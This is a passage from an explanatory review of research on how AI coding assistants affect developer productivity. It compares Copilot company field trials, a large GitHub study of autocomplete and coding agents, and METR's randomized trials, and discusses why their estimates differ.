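Despite the thousands of participants, the estimates are imprecise, partly because developers' output varies so much. At all three companies, most developers completed no pull requests in most weeks. Many developers who were offered Copilot also didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the company opened Copilot to the control group in April, which left little time for a comparison. At the manufacturer, some teams got access only six weeks before others.

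Because not everyone offered Copilot used it, the 26% estimates the effect on people who used it because they were offered it. Cui and colleagues compared everyone offered the tool with everyone else, then scaled up the difference. For example, if the offer raised average output by 10% and led 40% of people to use Copilot, the estimated effect on those users would be 25%. A company that makes the tool available should expect a smaller average gain, at least until most of its developers use it.

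Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was 39% fewer pull requests, but the margin of error was too wide for the result to be very informative by itself. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests about 10% more often after developers adopted Copilot, while at Accenture the success rate of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) fell by 17%. Newer employees at Microsoft were more likely to adopt Copilot, and Cui and colleagues found suggestive evidence that they also gained more from it, which gives some support to the idea that novices gain most.

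### Comparing 126% with 26%

Comparing the field trials' 26% with the 2022 experiment's 126% assumes that developers worked the same hours with and without Copilot, and that their pull requests contained the same amount of work. The gain per hour was larger than 26% if Copilot users worked fewer hours, and smaller if they split their work into smaller pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, but they could not check this against the code.

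Chance may explain part of the gap, because the two results' confidence intervals overlap. When the 2022 result is converted to a gain in output, its interval starts at 27%, and the field trials' interval ends at 46%.

The experiment and the field trials could also both be right. If Copilot cut the time spent on 37% of a developer's work by 55.8% and did nothing for the rest, it would save about 21% of the developer's total time, which matches the gain in the field trials. Nobody measured that share in these trials, but 37% of a 40-hour week is about 15 hours, a believable amount of time to spend writing new code.

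### Much more code, slightly more software

Somebody still has to review a pull request, combine it with other changes and publish a release, which is a version that people can install or use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate how much of a gain in coding remains by the time of release.

The study by Demirer and colleagues is observational, since developers chose when to start using AI. The researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They avoided controls from the same year because some might have been using AI privately. They then measured how far each person's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption had moved from its earlier average.

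The autocomplete group subscribed to Copilot in 2022. In 2025, the later groups adopted coding agents, which edit files and run commands to carry out a task. Some work alongside the developer, and others work unattended and return a pull request.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, as predicted by the model below | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
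| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The estimated effects of autocomplete and both kinds of agent add up to about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The estimates come from different groups of adopters, so the totals do not describe any one group's gain. Unattended agents add nothing to the release total because they cannot publish releases.

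Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding what to build. If AI triples the amount of code but nobody has more time to review it, most of the extra code does not become extra finished work.

In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next grows by (*θA^ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the incoming material and *ρ* reflects how well that material can substitute for human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value this far below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for review. With these values, 3.28 times as many lines leads to 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as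 many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five results. They call the model highly stylised. It holds human effort fixed at every stage, but a developer who saves time on coding could spend that time reviewing. For agents working alongside developers, the model's predictions for files, commits and pull requests are far too low, perhaps because agents also help with those later stages. If so, better agents could ease the bottleneck.

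People may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busier, which would make it look more useful than it is. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. They treat this as an upper limit on the bias, since Docker may itself increase commits. The 23% is about a fifth of the 109% increase for agents, but almost two-thirds of the 36% for autocomplete.

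The autocomplete estimates from Demirer and colleagues only roughly match the company trials, although the researchers describe the two sets of results as consistent. They found 36% more commits and 11% more pull requests, while the trials found 14% more commits and 26% more pull requests. The trials' wide intervals make it hard to tell how much of this difference is real.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for effects on software users. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by the number of ratings, stayed roughly flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not be finding them.

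### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR's 2025 trial measured time directly, as the 2022 experiment did, but on real work. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, Becker and colleagues randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

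Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, equivalent to about 16% less output per hour. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In the 2022 experiment, participants' average estimate was below the measured saving.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

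Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to software development in general. They found evidence that the slowdown was partly due to the developers' familiarity with their projects and to the projects' size and complexity. They say their findings are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The 2022 web server was a small new project, so the two trials do not contradict each other. Becker and colleagues also expected that more reliable AI could speed up even the developers they studied.

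They also object to measuring productivity by counting commits or pull requests, because AI can raise those counts without more work getting done. Developers may write longer code that does the same thing, or divide one change into several. In METR's own data, for example, tasks with AI produced 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, yet took longer to finish. Becker and colleagues avoided the problem by having developers define each task before learning whether they could use AI.

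The objection applies to both the company trials and the GitHub study. Demirer and colleagues reply that splitting up work would inflate the later counts and hide some of the shrinkage they found, and that commits did not get shorter after adoption. Their reply supports the finding that gains shrink in the later counts, but it does not show that 26% more pull requests means 26% more useful work.

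### Why METR's second trial was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

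METR thinks both estimates are probably too low because the developers and tasks in the study differed systematically from those left out, a problem known as a selection effect. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which kept time savings of 90% out of the data.

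Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI. If these were mainly the slow tasks, the average time without AI was too low, which would again understate the benefit of AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

An outside analysis of the same data supports the concern about missing tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Losing more of those tasks than others would lower the average speedup.

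The change from 19% slower to 18% faster among returning developers therefore can't be used to measure how much the tools improved. METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. The time spent on each task was also hard to record because some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited.

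Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The estimates may differ partly because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR doubts these estimates because developers in its 2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

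METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, returned to giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody worked without AI, so the result cannot be compared with the 55.8% figure.

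### What could explain the different results?

The table covers the studies that compared work with and without AI. Its last column converts time savings into output, assuming unchanged hours.

| Study | Tool | People | Work | Measured effect | Change in output (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Copilot autocomplete | 95 freelancers, 70 finishers | One small web server | 55.8% less time | +126% (+27% to +810%) |
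| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Copilot autocomplete | 4,867 company developers | Their ordinary jobs | 26% more pull requests | +26% (+6% to +46%) |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2022 | Copilot autocomplete | About 14,000 GitHub users | Public projects | 36% more commits, 10% more releases | +10% to +36%, depending on the measure |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2022 and 2025 combined | Autocomplete and agents | More than 100,000 GitHub users | Public projects | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | +30% to +180%, depending on the measure |
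| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 16 experienced developers | Their own mature projects | 19% more time | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| METR, late 2025 | Latest AI tools, including agents | 10 returning developers | Their own projects | 18% less time | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| METR, late 2025 | Latest AI tools, including agents | 47 new developers | Their own projects, some newer and smaller | 4% less time | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

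Differences between tools cannot fully explain why the results vary. Microsoft's trial used the same product as the web server experiment and began less than three months after it ended, but found a much smaller gain. METR's 2025 participants had far more capable AI than participants in either earlier study, but they slowed down.

The type of work is a more likely explanation. The freelancers wrote a new program from complete instructions, while METR's participants changed large projects that they already knew well, where AI was less useful to them and could make more mistakes. METR found larger slowdowns on the tasks developers knew best, though it cautions that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about particular kinds of task.

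The studies also defined finished work differently. The 2022 experiment stopped timing when the code passed twelve tests, but METR counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers. That extra step can matter a lot. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects.

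Pay may also help explain why the results differed. The freelancers earned more for finishing quickly, while METR paid its developers by the hour and company developers had no special reason to hurry.

No study isolates any of these causes, because the studies differ from one another in several ways at once. The web server experiment and the Microsoft trial differed in people, work, pay and measure of output. Even METR's two trials, which shared a design and some participants, differed in tools, pay and the tasks people were willing to submit. To separate the effects, researchers would need to vary one of these conditions within a single trial, for example by giving the same developers both familiar and unfamiliar projects and randomising their access to AI on each.
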